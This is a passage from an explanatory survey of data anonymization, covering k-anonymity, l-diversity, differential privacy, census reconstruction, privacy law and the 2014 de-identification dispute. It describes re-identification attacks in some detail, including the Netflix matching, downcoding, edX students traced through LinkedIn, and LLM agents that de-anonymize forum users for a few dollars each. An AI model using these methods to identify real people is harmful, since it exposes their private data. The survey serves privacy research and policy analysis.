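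l-diversity and t-closeness reduced the damage but did not prevent it, because two varied lists can still have only one value in common. They also cost a lot of detail. In the larger database, the average group had 45 people under 10-anonymity, about 450 when the researchers added 5-diversity, and about 1,300 when they added t-closeness with t = 0.4. Raising k also reduced the number of exact matches, again by making the groups larger.

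The experiment assumes that the attacker knows the target is in both releases and can find the right group in each. Some programs always let the attacker find the group. For one that publishes group averages, a simple guess found the right group about 70 percent of the time.

Ganta and colleagues do not call their result a flaw in the earlier schemes, since nobody had designed them for independent releases. This is generous, because Sweeney had already noted in 2002 that data holders usually act independently, and people visit more than one hospital. The label "hollow" fits here too, because a rule that protects patients only while no other hospital publishes does not address the original concern that strangers could learn a patient's diagnosis.

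### When any detail can identify someone

All of these attacks work even if the data holder has correctly listed the fields an outsider might know. Two data releases in 2006 made it hard to believe that data holders had listed those fields correctly.

In August of that year the internet company AOL released 20 million search queries covering three months, with each user's name replaced by a number. For the *New York Times* article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) read hundreds of one user's searches, including searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people named Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. "Those are my searches," she told them (quoted in Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher*, 2006). She often looked up her friends' illnesses,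 so a stranger reading the log could easily have thought she had those illnesses herself. Li and colleagues note that false beliefs of this kind can also do harm.

Two months later Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use, with the date of each rating but no names. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

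Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an attacker would need to know. They took a few ratings from a subscriber's record, added errors, and had a program search for the record. The program scored every record by how closely its ratings and dates agreed with what the attacker knew, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It reported a match only if the best score beat the next best by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

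Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 percent of subscribers, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, the figure was 68 percent. Without any dates, an attacker could still single out 84 percent by knowing eight films outside the 500 most rated, even if two were wrong, and a colleague could learn that much in conversation.

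Since Netflix had published the records of less than an eighth of its subscribers, the program might have matched a target to someone else's record. To check, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and the program usually reported correctly that the person was missing. They also asked some acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of those histories in the data. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one history and at most 5 of 229 in the other, far too few to hide anyone.

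These percentages come from simulated attackers, who were given details taken from the records themselves. In a much smaller test with real outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users and found two matches. The matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two identities, but coincidence is very unlikely. One of the matched Netflix records included ratings of films about politics, religion and gay life that the user had not rated publicly.

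The AOL and Netflix cases both show that removing names does not protect people, as Sweeney had already shown in 1997. Neither company had k-anonymized its data, so the cases don't show a k-anonymous release failing, but they do count against k-anonymity's assumption that a data holder can list the identifying fields in advance. Netflix could not have drawn up such a list, because any film can help to identify someone who has mentioned it to a friend, and another subscriber may want to keep the same film private. Cohen reports that defenders of k-anonymity replied that experts are good at judging what outsiders can find out. That may be true of birth dates and ZIP codes, but it is hard to see how an expert could judge which films half a million people have talked about.

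By 2005, database researchers had shown that if a cautious data holder treats every field as part of the quasi-identifier, k-anonymity destroys most of the useful detail in records with many fields. Thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible sets of answers, roughly three for every American, so few people share all their answers with anyone else. As the number of fields grows, a person's nearest match in the data also tends to be almost as different from them as the most distant record. Any group of k people then mixes very different records, and the holder has to blur or remove nearly everything to make them look alike. K-anonymity would have worked badly on Netflix's data, because even ignoring the ratings and dates, most subscribers had nobody else in the file whose list of films overlapped theirs by more than half.

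### Why the repairs kept failing

k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness all set conditions on the published table. They require enough rows in each group, enough variety among the diagnoses, or a mix of diagnoses close to the overall one. This makes them easy to check, which was one of k-anonymity's attractions. But what a table reveals also depends on how the program chose it.

The seven patients born in 1930 show this most clearly. Suppose another hospital's program always merges November with December, regardless of the diagnoses. It would publish the same table, and an attacker could learn only that two of the seven have HIV. When the program merges months only if it has to, an attacker can infer from the same table that Andre and Kim are the two. No condition on the table can distinguish these cases, because the tables are identical.

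A program could also meet k-anonymity while deliberately hiding the original data in its output, for instance in the order of the rows. Cohen notes that researchers have long known about such contrived programs. They are weak evidence about real releases, since no honest hospital would use one. The minimality attack is more serious because it works against ordinary programs, which blur the data as little as they can, as their users want.

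The composition attack has a related cause. If Alice's employer can find her group in a release under these rules, he gets a list of diagnoses that is certain to include hers. Each further list can only narrow the possibilities. Longer or more varied lists slow this down, but the possibilities will keep narrowing as long as the program publishes true diagnoses for groups that outsiders can find. Preventing this requires limiting how much one person's record can affect what the program is likely to publish, as differential privacy does.

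## Differential privacy, from 2006: a weaker definition that held

In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. This goal is close to semantic security, with a database in place of a message. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that the goal was out of reach and introduced a weaker definition, which limits the effect of one person's record.

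### Why no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal

In Dwork's example, exact height is a sensitive fact, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out Gross's height. Without the database, they would learn little from the hint. Gross need not be in the data, so she could not have protected herself by refusing to take part.

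Dwork and Moni Naor proved that a hint of this kind exists for almost any useful release. In a one-bit version, a hospital is about to publish the number of patients it treated last year. A clerk who knows the number and whether Bob has HIV tells Alice either "Bob has HIV if the number is odd, and not if it's even" or the reverse, whichever is true. Alice can't predict whether the number is odd, so she learns nothing about Bob from the hint alone. When the hospital publishes the number, she learns Bob's status, because the hint is a ciphertext from a one-time pad and the key is whether the number is odd or even.

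A longer secret needs a longer key, but a useful release contains enough unpredictable facts to supply one. Small errors in the statistics don't prevent the attack either, because cryptographic methods can extract the same key from slightly different versions of the answers. Encryption avoids the problem because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas any reader of a database release may be the attacker.

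The example of the clerk is contrived, but ordinary research can do similar harm. If a study shows that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer may raise premiums for a smoker who took no part in it. Meeting Dalenius's goal would mean suppressing the finding.

### Limiting the effect of one record

Dwork's weaker requirement is that any outcome should be nearly as likely whether or not a given person's record is in the data. The smoker's premium would have gone up without her, so the increase doesn't count as a failure. Formally, a program K satisfies ε-differential privacy if

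Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for all datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and for every set S of possible outputs. Pr is the probability over the program's own random choices, and e is about 2.718. The factor e^ε is 1 when ε is 0, about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 when ε is 1. S could be all the outputs that would lead an insurer to turn Gross down. If the chance of that is 10 percent without her record, then at ε = 0.1 it is at most about 11 percent with it.

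Randomized response, a survey method from the 1960s, satisfies the definition. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have used an illegal drug. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

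If 300 of the 1,000 have used the drug, the researcher should expect 225 "yes" answers from them and 175 from the other 700, for a total of 400. Doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting one half recovers the true 30 percent. The estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, or 0.3 points with 100,000 people. The answers reveal much less about each individual. If Alice thought there was a 10 percent chance that Bob had used the drug, hearing him say "yes" raises that chance only to 25 percent.

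A hospital that holds the true records needs less noise. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so the hospital adds a random number whose probability shrinks by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. Changing the true count by 1 shifts this distribution by one step, which changes the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the typical error is about 10, which hardly matters for a count of 50,000 but hides whether a count is 0 or 1.

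### Where the definition improves on k-anonymity

Differential privacy sets a condition on the program, whereas k-anonymity sets one on the published table. Neither of the two programs that could have published the table of patients born in 1930 meets this condition, because neither uses randomness. If a program without randomness has an output that depends on the data, then for some dataset, changing one record changes the output. The original output goes from probability 1 to 0, which no value of ε permits. The disadvantage of differential privacy is that an auditor can't check the guarantee by looking at a table and has to examine the program.

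The definition also assumes nothing about what an attacker knows. Even an attacker who has every other record in the file can multiply the odds of a guess about Bob by at most e^ε, as when Alice's odds went from 1:9 to 1:3. Under this definition, Netflix would not have needed to work out which films its subscribers had discussed with friends.

The guarantee still holds after post-processing, meaning any further computation on the output, because the inequality covers every set of outputs, including the set from which a given computation produces a given result. An attacker can therefore combine the output with newspapers, voter lists or later leaks without weakening the limit on how much Bob's record can affect the result.

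Each additional release weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If two hospitals each publish with ε = 0.1, using independent noise, the limit for a patient of both is 0.2, because the probabilities multiply and so the exponents add. This limit holds even if the hospitals don't know about each other, the same situation in which two k-anonymous tables gave away Alice's diagnosis. Dwork showed that the guarantee also holds when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. But 100 releases at 0.1 add up to ε = 10, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000. Someone therefore has to track the total and stop answering when it reaches a set limit, the "privacy budget".

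Groups get less protection than individuals. For c people the factor is e^(cε), so at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.6 for a family of five and 22,000 for a group of 100. Dwork intended this, since the purpose of statistics is to reveal facts about large groups. Such facts can still harm a person, as they did the smoker, so a company overstates differential privacy if it advertises it as a guarantee that nobody can learn anything about you. When ε is small, differential privacy does address the concern behind k-anonymity, that a stranger could use a release to read what a patient told a hospital.

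### How the parameters can empty the guarantee

A survey in which people lie once in 8.9 million answers satisfies differential privacy with ε = 16, but it gives respondents almost no protection. Customers can't tell from the name "differential privacy" alone which ε a company chose.

Defining a record narrowly can hide the same problem. Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, and the designer decides what counts as a record. If AOL had protected each search with ε = 0.1, a user with 300 searches would have had a combined guarantee of ε = 30, which is far weaker. Protecting the user's whole search history at ε = 0.1 would have required much more noise.

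Resetting the privacy budget also weakens the guarantee. Apple uses a form of randomized response to collect data such as emoji use from its customers' devices. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Jun Tang and colleagues found that each submission had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 each day, which adds up to 480 over a month. These totals are upper limits, and the actual leakage may have been far smaller, but a limit that high guarantees almost no privacy.

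The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting files, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 330 million. The bureau divided this budget among many tables and levels of geography, so the limit for any single statistic is much tighter. The total is still too large to show by itself that the files are safe, so that evidence has to come from testing them against attacks.

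In March 2025, NIST published its current guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It arranges the things a buyer should check in a pyramid. ε and the unit of protection are at the top, and they depend on lower layers such as security and how the data were collected. It also lists common mistakes, which it calls privacy hazards. NIST hopes the guidelines will help buyers assess vendors' claims, and gives the example of a vendor who says its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The guidelines are only advice, so a vendor can still choose a very large ε and advertise differential privacy.

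### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because it found that it could rebuild individual records from its 2010 tables. It had protected that census by swapping some households between locations and publishing totals. It had stricter rules for samples of individual records, including a minimum of 100,000 people per area, but it published tables for single census blocks, some of which had one resident.

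The smallest blocks are easy to reconstruct. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, describe a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gives the person's race as white, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. For larger blocks, they treated every published total in 34 groups of tables as an equation and had a computer search for a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

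In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that practically infinitely many reconstructions would fit the tables, so a match to any one of them proves little. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how much two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution exists if ages are grouped into 38 bands. Across the country, at most about 20 percent of reconstructed records could differ from the file used to make the tables. An outsider can do the same calculation to find which blocks were reconstructed exactly.

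A reconstructed record has no name, so the researchers matched each record's block, sex and age to lists of names and addresses. They counted a match as correct if the race and ethnicity in the reconstructed record agreed with the person's confidential census answers. With commercial lists from around 2010, they made 166 million matches, of which 68 million were correct. With a list as accurate as the census itself, 208.5 million of 267.8 million matches were correct.

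In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) argued that the bureau had no control group for earlier versions of these figures, and that chance would produce most of the matches. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) proposed a simple baseline, which is to guess that everyone belongs to the majority group in their block. Francis called this a "non-attack" because census tables are supposed to allow that guess.

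Abowd and colleagues later ran this baseline and another that guesses at random in proportion to the block's population. The table gives the percentage of matches that were correct with the accurate list. The last column covers people in blocks with one possible solution who are the only person there of their sex and age band and whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in the block.

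| Method | Everyone | People who stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common group | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the national totals. With the commercial lists, guessing the most common group did better than the reconstruction, 45.9 percent to 41.2 percent. Most people live among neighbors of their own race, and a correct guess based on the neighbors reveals nothing about anyone's census form. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents identified as white in 2020, so an outsider could guess a resident's race just as well if the resident had never answered the census.

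The last column is a better test of the attack. It covers the roughly 3.4 million people who stand out in this way, and the attack correctly identified the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million of them. Guessing the most common group always fails for these people, so the proportional guess is the fairer comparison. Differential privacy limits this kind of harm, which depends on the person having answered the census. Without that answer, the reconstruction would have contained no record for an attacker to match.

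The 95 percent figure does make the attack look more effective than it is. It is the success rate among people who really differ from their neighbors, and an outsider can't be certain who they are, because the bureau had swapped some households. Ruggles also argues that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. Most reconstructed records are wrong if ages have to be exact, since only 47 percent match the original answers on every field, but 92 percent match when ages are grouped into bands.

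Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 data and repeated the attack. For the people who stand out, 21.8 percent of matches were correct, barely better than proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households still left 77.9 percent correct, and it distorted most statistics far more than the 2020 system did. The researchers worked for the bureau or its contractors and were defending its decision, but they published their code and the inputs for the reconstruction. The test covers one kind of attack, so it supports the 2020 settings but doesn't prove they would withstand a stronger one.

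The bureau can no longer use this protection for new products. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion", which means adding random values to data. The order makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban covers differentially private noise and swapping, and responds to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and trustworthy. Noise does distort figures for small places, but the order rules out differential privacy at any value of ε, because every useful differentially private program is random.

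Data holders also use coarsening, which Sweeney called generalization, and suppression to reach k-anonymity. Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Census Bureau closer to its 1980 standards. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 1980 suppression rules to the 2010 data, they had to withhold up to 87.7 percent of the block-level redistricting tables. Coarsening alone is not enough, since the 2010 block tables already grouped most ages into bands. The bureau plans to release a trial product in mid-2027 showing how it might protect the 2030 census under the new rules.

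## k-anonymity in law and practice, 2010 to 2026

By 2010 researchers had found several ways to attack k-anonymity and the methods meant to repair it, and the legal scholar Paul Ohm had alerted lawyers to the problem in *Broken Promises of Privacy*. Data holders kept using k-anonymity, mainly because privacy laws require less than privacy researchers do. Harvard and MIT used it to publish the records of 476,532 online students, and in 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search records under a rule that resembles it.

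### What the law requires

De-identification means altering records so that nobody can tie them to the people they describe. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining de-identification* that data holders do it more for legal than technical reasons, because the law regulates data that identifies people.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is "very small", provided that the expert has suitable knowledge and documents the analysis. FERPA, which covers US student records, forbids releases that would let someone without "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances" identify a student with reasonable certainty. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether someone is identifiable depends only on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. Cohen contrasts these standards with cryptographic definitions, which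 typically assume nothing about an attacker's methods or outside knowledge.

None of these laws requires k-anonymity, but it gives data holders a number to show regulators. The US Department of Education notes in its guidance that statisticians treat three people as the smallest acceptable group and sometimes use a minimum of five or ten. Harvard and MIT chose k = 5 on that basis. FERPA's test also suits k-anonymity because it excludes attackers with personal knowledge, and Sweeney designed k-anonymity to stop a stranger with a voter list. A test like FERPA's would ignore Alice, who saw the ambulance take Bob away.

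### The dispute of 2014

In June 2014 Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published a report subtitled *De-identification Does Work*. They argued that data holders can de-identify the vast majority of information with strong protection and keep it usable. ITIF's *Protecting Data Innovation and Privacy* (2014) called it a "myth" that nobody can fully strip identities from a dataset, and warned that this belief was holding back work in health care and public safety.

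Cavoukian and Castro pointed out that the Netflix study had confidently identified only two of 480,189 subscribers. Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No silver bullet* that the two matches were a proof of concept, not a success rate. They said the study's main result was how little an attacker needs to know about a subscriber's tastes to find that person's record. If someone filmed themselves defeating a car's security system, they added, it would reassure nobody that thieves had so far stolen only one car in a million that way.

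El Emam and Arbuckle, who both worked for a company that anonymizes health data, defended Cavoukian and Castro in *De-Identification*. They objected to the car comparison because a hack that works on one car works on every car of that model, whereas identifying one record doesn't make the other records identifiable. That is true, but it also weakens Cavoukian and Castro's argument, because a demonstration on a few people can't show that the rest of the file is safe any more than it can show that the whole file is exposed.

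El Emam and Arbuckle's main evidence was a systematic review that found 14 known re-identification attacks. Only two targeted data that had been de-identified according to existing standards, and both had very low success rates. Two attacks are thin evidence, and a review can count only published ones. Narayanan and Felten note that journals regularly reject re-identification work for being too simple, and a data broker who identified people for profit would have no reason to publish.

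They also objected that Cavoukian and Castro considered only attackers who use free public data and try to identify people in bulk. This leaves out a spouse, a nosy neighbor, an investigator with one target, and a data broker with its own files. El Emam and Arbuckle replied that their method does assess the risk from acquaintances, and that the real problem was that few data holders used it.

El Emam and Narayanan had already assessed the same data for the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million contest to predict patients' future health from their insurance claims. El Emam's team de-identified the claims and estimated the probability of identifying a patient at 0.84 percent. The organizers then asked Narayanan to attack the data before they released it, and he estimated that an attacker might identify up to 12.5 percent of patients.

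The gap came from different assumptions about what the attacker knows. El Emam's team assumed that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's medical events, such as a heart attack before a broken arm. Narayanan assumed that the attacker would know the year of each visit and, according to El Emam and Arbuckle, seven of the patient's diagnosis codes. About a quarter of patients had seven or more codes, and such an attacker could single out roughly half of those, or 12.5 percent of all patients. El Emam and Arbuckle object that most patients don't know their own codes, and that anyone who knew seven of a patient's codes would learn little more from the data. They add that Narayanan's attack identified nobody, and that very few records matched when they compared the data with California hospital records.

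El Emam and Arbuckle have the better argument about this dataset. Few attackers know seven diagnosis codes, and Narayanan himself thought El Emam's team had done as well as anyone could for a public release. But Narayanan and Felten are right about such estimates, which they consider weak lower bounds on the risk at most. A different guess about the attacker's knowledge raised the estimate about fifteenfold, and no experiment on the data could show which guess was right.

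Both sides accepted that data with many details about each person are hard to protect. Cavoukian and Castro suggested sharing such data only under strict legal agreements, and ITIF's *Meet New "De-identification Deniers"* (2014) called for research into new methods. Narayanan and Felten thought this conceded most of the argument, because most useful datasets are now this detailed. In the Netflix contest data, for example, the average customer had 213 ratings, each with a date. Narayanan and Felten also pointed out that nobody can take back a published dataset. A software company can patch a flaw in its product, but anyone who has downloaded a flawed dataset can keep it and try new attacks on it for years.

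Defenders also accused the critics of demanding perfection. El Emam and Arbuckle write that zero risk is impossible, and that refusing every risk would end data sharing. Barth-Jones, who had questioned the match to Governor Weld, compared de-identification to door locks and seatbelts, which are worth having because they greatly reduce a risk (quoted in IAPP's *Barth-Jones: Does De-Identification Work?*). This is a good answer to anyone who wants zero risk, but differential privacy doesn't promise zero risk either, and it doesn't require guessing what the attacker knows. The seatbelt comparison is also imperfect, because researchers can count road deaths, whereas people rarely find out that someone has identified them in a dataset.

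### Recovering the hidden values

Neither side in 2014 had questioned whether k-anonymity protects people when the data holder treats every field as part of the quasi-identifier. Earlier attacks on k-anonymity do not work in that case, but in 2022 Cohen introduced downcoding, which does. It recovers some of the detail that an anonymization program has blurred, using only the published table and general knowledge of how the program works.

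Cohen's smallest example has four people and two facts about each, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table shows two possible releases, with a question mark for each hidden value. Both releases are 2-anonymous even when the quasi-identifier includes both facts.

| Person | Old | Rich | Lighter blurring (old, rich) | Heavier blurring (old, rich) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1, ? | ?, ? |
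| B | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | ?, ? |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1, ? | ?, 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | ?, 0 |

In the lighter release, A matches C and B matches D. A reader who knows that the program hides values only when it has to can infer that exactly one of A and C is rich. If both were rich, or neither were, the program could have published their values and their rows would still have matched. The reader therefore knows that the data contained one rich old person, one old person who isn't rich, and two people who are neither rich nor old. The rich old person is unique, so the recovered table is not 2-anonymous.

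The same reasoning works on the heavier release. Each pair of hidden values in matching rows must contain one 0 and one 1, because the program would have published them if they were equal. The reader can work out everything except whether the old person in the first pair is also the rich one.

Cohen proved that this can happen on a large scale with any program that is hierarchical and minimal. A hierarchical program replaces values only with broader categories from a fixed scheme, such as city, country and continent. A program is minimal if restoring any detail to its output would break the scheme or k-anonymity. For any k of 2 or more, there is a distribution of data and a scheme of categories for which every such program leaks. With probability very close to 1, an attacker can narrow down the values of at least three-eighths of the attributes in a share of the records that does not shrink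 as the file grows. The result requires the number of attributes to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of records. The attacker needs to know k, the scheme and the distribution the data came from, but nothing about any individual.

The proof uses data in clusters. Suppose ten patients have nearly the same results on 40 tests, except that one patient's results are erratic and fall far from the others on about half the tests. With k = 10, the program puts all ten in one group. It publishes a narrow range for each test on which that patient is close to the others, and has to publish a wide range for the rest. A reader can therefore see which of that patient's results were far from the others. The probability that a second patient with equally erratic results would have the same pattern is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

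A description that fits only one person may matter under the GDPR, which treats singling someone out as a way of identifying them. Cohen and Kobbi Nissim had earlier proposed a mathematical version of this idea, called predicate singling-out. An anonymization program fails their test if a reader of its output can write a description that fits exactly one person in the data and would almost never fit a random member of the population. In their first attack on k-anonymity, the attacker takes the description shared by a group of k matching records and adds a detail that each member has with probability 1/k. When k is large, exactly one member has that detail about 37 percent of the time, but the attacker can't tell which guesses succeeded. Downcoding instead produces a long list of descriptions, and with high probability every one fits exactly one person. Cohen argues that a program open to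 such attacks does not legally anonymize data, although this is a proposed reading of the GDPR and not a rule in it.

The theorem disproves the claim that k-anonymity protects people whatever the data look like, as long as every field is in the quasi-identifier. It also applies to l-diversity and t-closeness, which add nothing to k-anonymity when every field is included. But Cohen built the distributions for the proof, did not test any real anonymization software, and knows of no common package that guarantees minimal output. Cohen suggests that an analyst might naturally sort a large dataset into clusters of about k records before choosing categories, which could create the conditions for an attack. The theorem does not show how often real releases leak in this way.

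### Three students on LinkedIn

Cohen also attacked a real release. Harvard and MIT had collected data on 597,692 people who registered for courses on edX, an online teaching platform. Harvard professors of computer science and statistics oversaw the anonymization, with advice from the universities' lawyers, and the team judged that re-identification had a "low probability". The published file covered 476,532 students and 16 courses, with k = 5.

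The team used 17 quasi-identifiers instead of one. The set of courses a student took was one of them, and each of the other 16 combined gender, birth year and country with the student's enrollment and number of forum posts in a single course. The team accepted that all of these facts might be public, but did not protect students from someone who knew about several courses at once. When Cohen combined all the fields, 33,925 students (7.1 percent) were unique.

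Some of them only seemed unique, because many students had not given their gender, birth year or education. An Italian woman born in 1986, for example, might match several records with blanks. Cohen therefore counted again, allowing each blank to hold any value, and found 9,125 students who were unambiguously unique. This figure is lower because students skipped questions, not because k-anonymity protected them. The table shows how many students would be unique to attackers who know less.

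| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Unique | Unambiguously unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows every listed field | all 17 quasi-identifiers | 33,925 | 9,125 |
| Casual acquaintance | gender, birth year, country, courses taken | 31,797 | 7,108 |
| Employer | gender, birth year, country, education, certificates earned | 5,542 | 732 |
| Classmate | number of forum posts in each course | 120 | 120 |

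The employer's figures come from the 16,224 students who had earned a certificate. Of the 732 who were unambiguously unique, 333 had failed at least one course, and an employer with their résumés could have found that out.

To test this, Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools and looked for 135 students who were unambiguously unique on their certificates plus at most one of gender, birth year and location. Cohen found matching profiles for three. All three had failed to complete a course, which their profiles didn't mention. Cohen's ethics board had ruled out contacting the students, so nobody confirmed the matches. Cohen is 90 to 95 percent confident that they are correct. The remaining doubt is mainly because LinkedIn gives only indirect evidence of a person's age and where they lived in 2013. Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted one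 after Cohen reported the first match.

Cohen identified three of the 135 edX students he searched for, but he chose students who were easy to single out, so the rate across the whole file would probably be lower. But k-anonymity did not protect the other 132 either, because their records were just as distinctive. Cohen probably couldn't identify them because they hadn't listed their certificates on LinkedIn or because his inexpensive account couldn't open their profiles. An employer who already has an applicant's résumé could use that instead of searching LinkedIn.

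The three matches do rebut the claim that nobody had shown a convincing failure in data that experts had de-identified under a privacy law. The edX team chose its quasi-identifiers badly, leaving out certificates even though edX and LinkedIn were then working together to let students display them. A defender could blame the failure on that choice, but defenders of k-anonymity had argued that experts are good at making it. If every release that fails counts as improperly de-identified, no failure could be evidence against the method.

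The release was badly implemented and did not meet the definition. 245 students were unique by their courses alone, which was one of the 17 quasi-identifiers. Cohen suspects that the team first made the course lists 5-anonymous and then broke some of the groups by deleting rows for other reasons. The larger failure is that the definition is too weak, because a file can be 5-anonymous for each of 17 quasi-identifiers separately and still leave thousands of students unique to someone who knows several of them.

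### Cheaper attacks

Because the GDPR considers only means that an attacker is reasonably likely to use, the cost of an attack matters. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that language models have lowered this cost. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarized each user's posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

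They also built a system to match profiles between two large collections, and measured its recall (the share of people it correctly identified) and precision (the share of its answers that were right). The system achieved up to 68 percent recall at 90 percent precision, while the best method without a language model had almost no recall. When they matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and required 99 percent precision, recall was 45.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a method adapted from the Netflix attack. When they linked Reddit users across film forums, recall was only 2.8 percent at the same precision.

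Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test profiles are easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They also tested the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, although the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

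All of these tests used free text, mostly written under pseudonyms, rather than k-anonymous tables. A language model can't tell five identical rows apart any better than a person can. But a k-anonymous table protects people only from attackers who know nothing useful beyond the quasi-identifier, and a model can now gather scattered facts about someone for a few dollars. That makes it harder for a data holder to argue that a field is safe because no one would bother to look it up.

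### The new European tests

On 4 September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its agency for failing banks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026. On the board's reading, the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital may be able to identify the patients in a set of records while a research institute that receives the records can't. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. The court also held that an organization that can identify people when it collects their data must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them.

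The final version of the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation is meant to replace guidance from 2014 (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The guidelines were still a draft on 19 October 2026, and the board was taking comments until 30 October (Chatzitheodorou, *It's all 'relative'*, 2026). EU lawmakers are also discussing the concept of personal data in separate legislation, so the standard could change again, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026).

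The draft sets out three tests, and data that pass all of them count as anonymous. The last column gives the result for a table whose only protection is k-anonymity.

| Test | What it requires | Can k-anonymity alone pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person | yes, if every field is in the quasi-identifier |
| No Linkage | nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere | only if outsiders know nothing beyond the quasi-identifier |
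| No Inference | nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's record | not reliably, even if every field is in the quasi-identifier |

Sweeney's 2-anonymous table of eleven patients illustrates the first and last rows. The board defines a record as everything in the data about one person, so the diagnosis is part of the record. With the diagnosis included, seven of the eleven patients have a unique combination of values, so the table fails No Record Isolation. The other four patients form two pairs with identical records. They pass that test but fail No Inference, because anyone who knows which pair a patient belongs to learns the diagnosis. Requiring the records in each group to match on every field would therefore prevent unique records but still allow this inference.

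The board's example of No Linkage is an opinion survey that has no demographic details and whose answers nobody has recorded elsewhere. Most k-anonymous tables contain demographic details. Putting those details in the quasi-identifier prevents one-to-one matches on them, but it does not prevent a match on a hospital visit that a newspaper has reported.

No Inference is close to differential privacy. The board suggests comparing what someone could infer about a person from the release with what they could infer from a version made without that person's record. An inference that works equally well both times reflects the population at large and doesn't count, as with the smoker's higher premium. The board sets no limit such as ε, so the data holder has to judge how much difference is too much. The board also allows for attackers who know how the anonymization process works, which covers downcoding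 and the earlier minimality attack.

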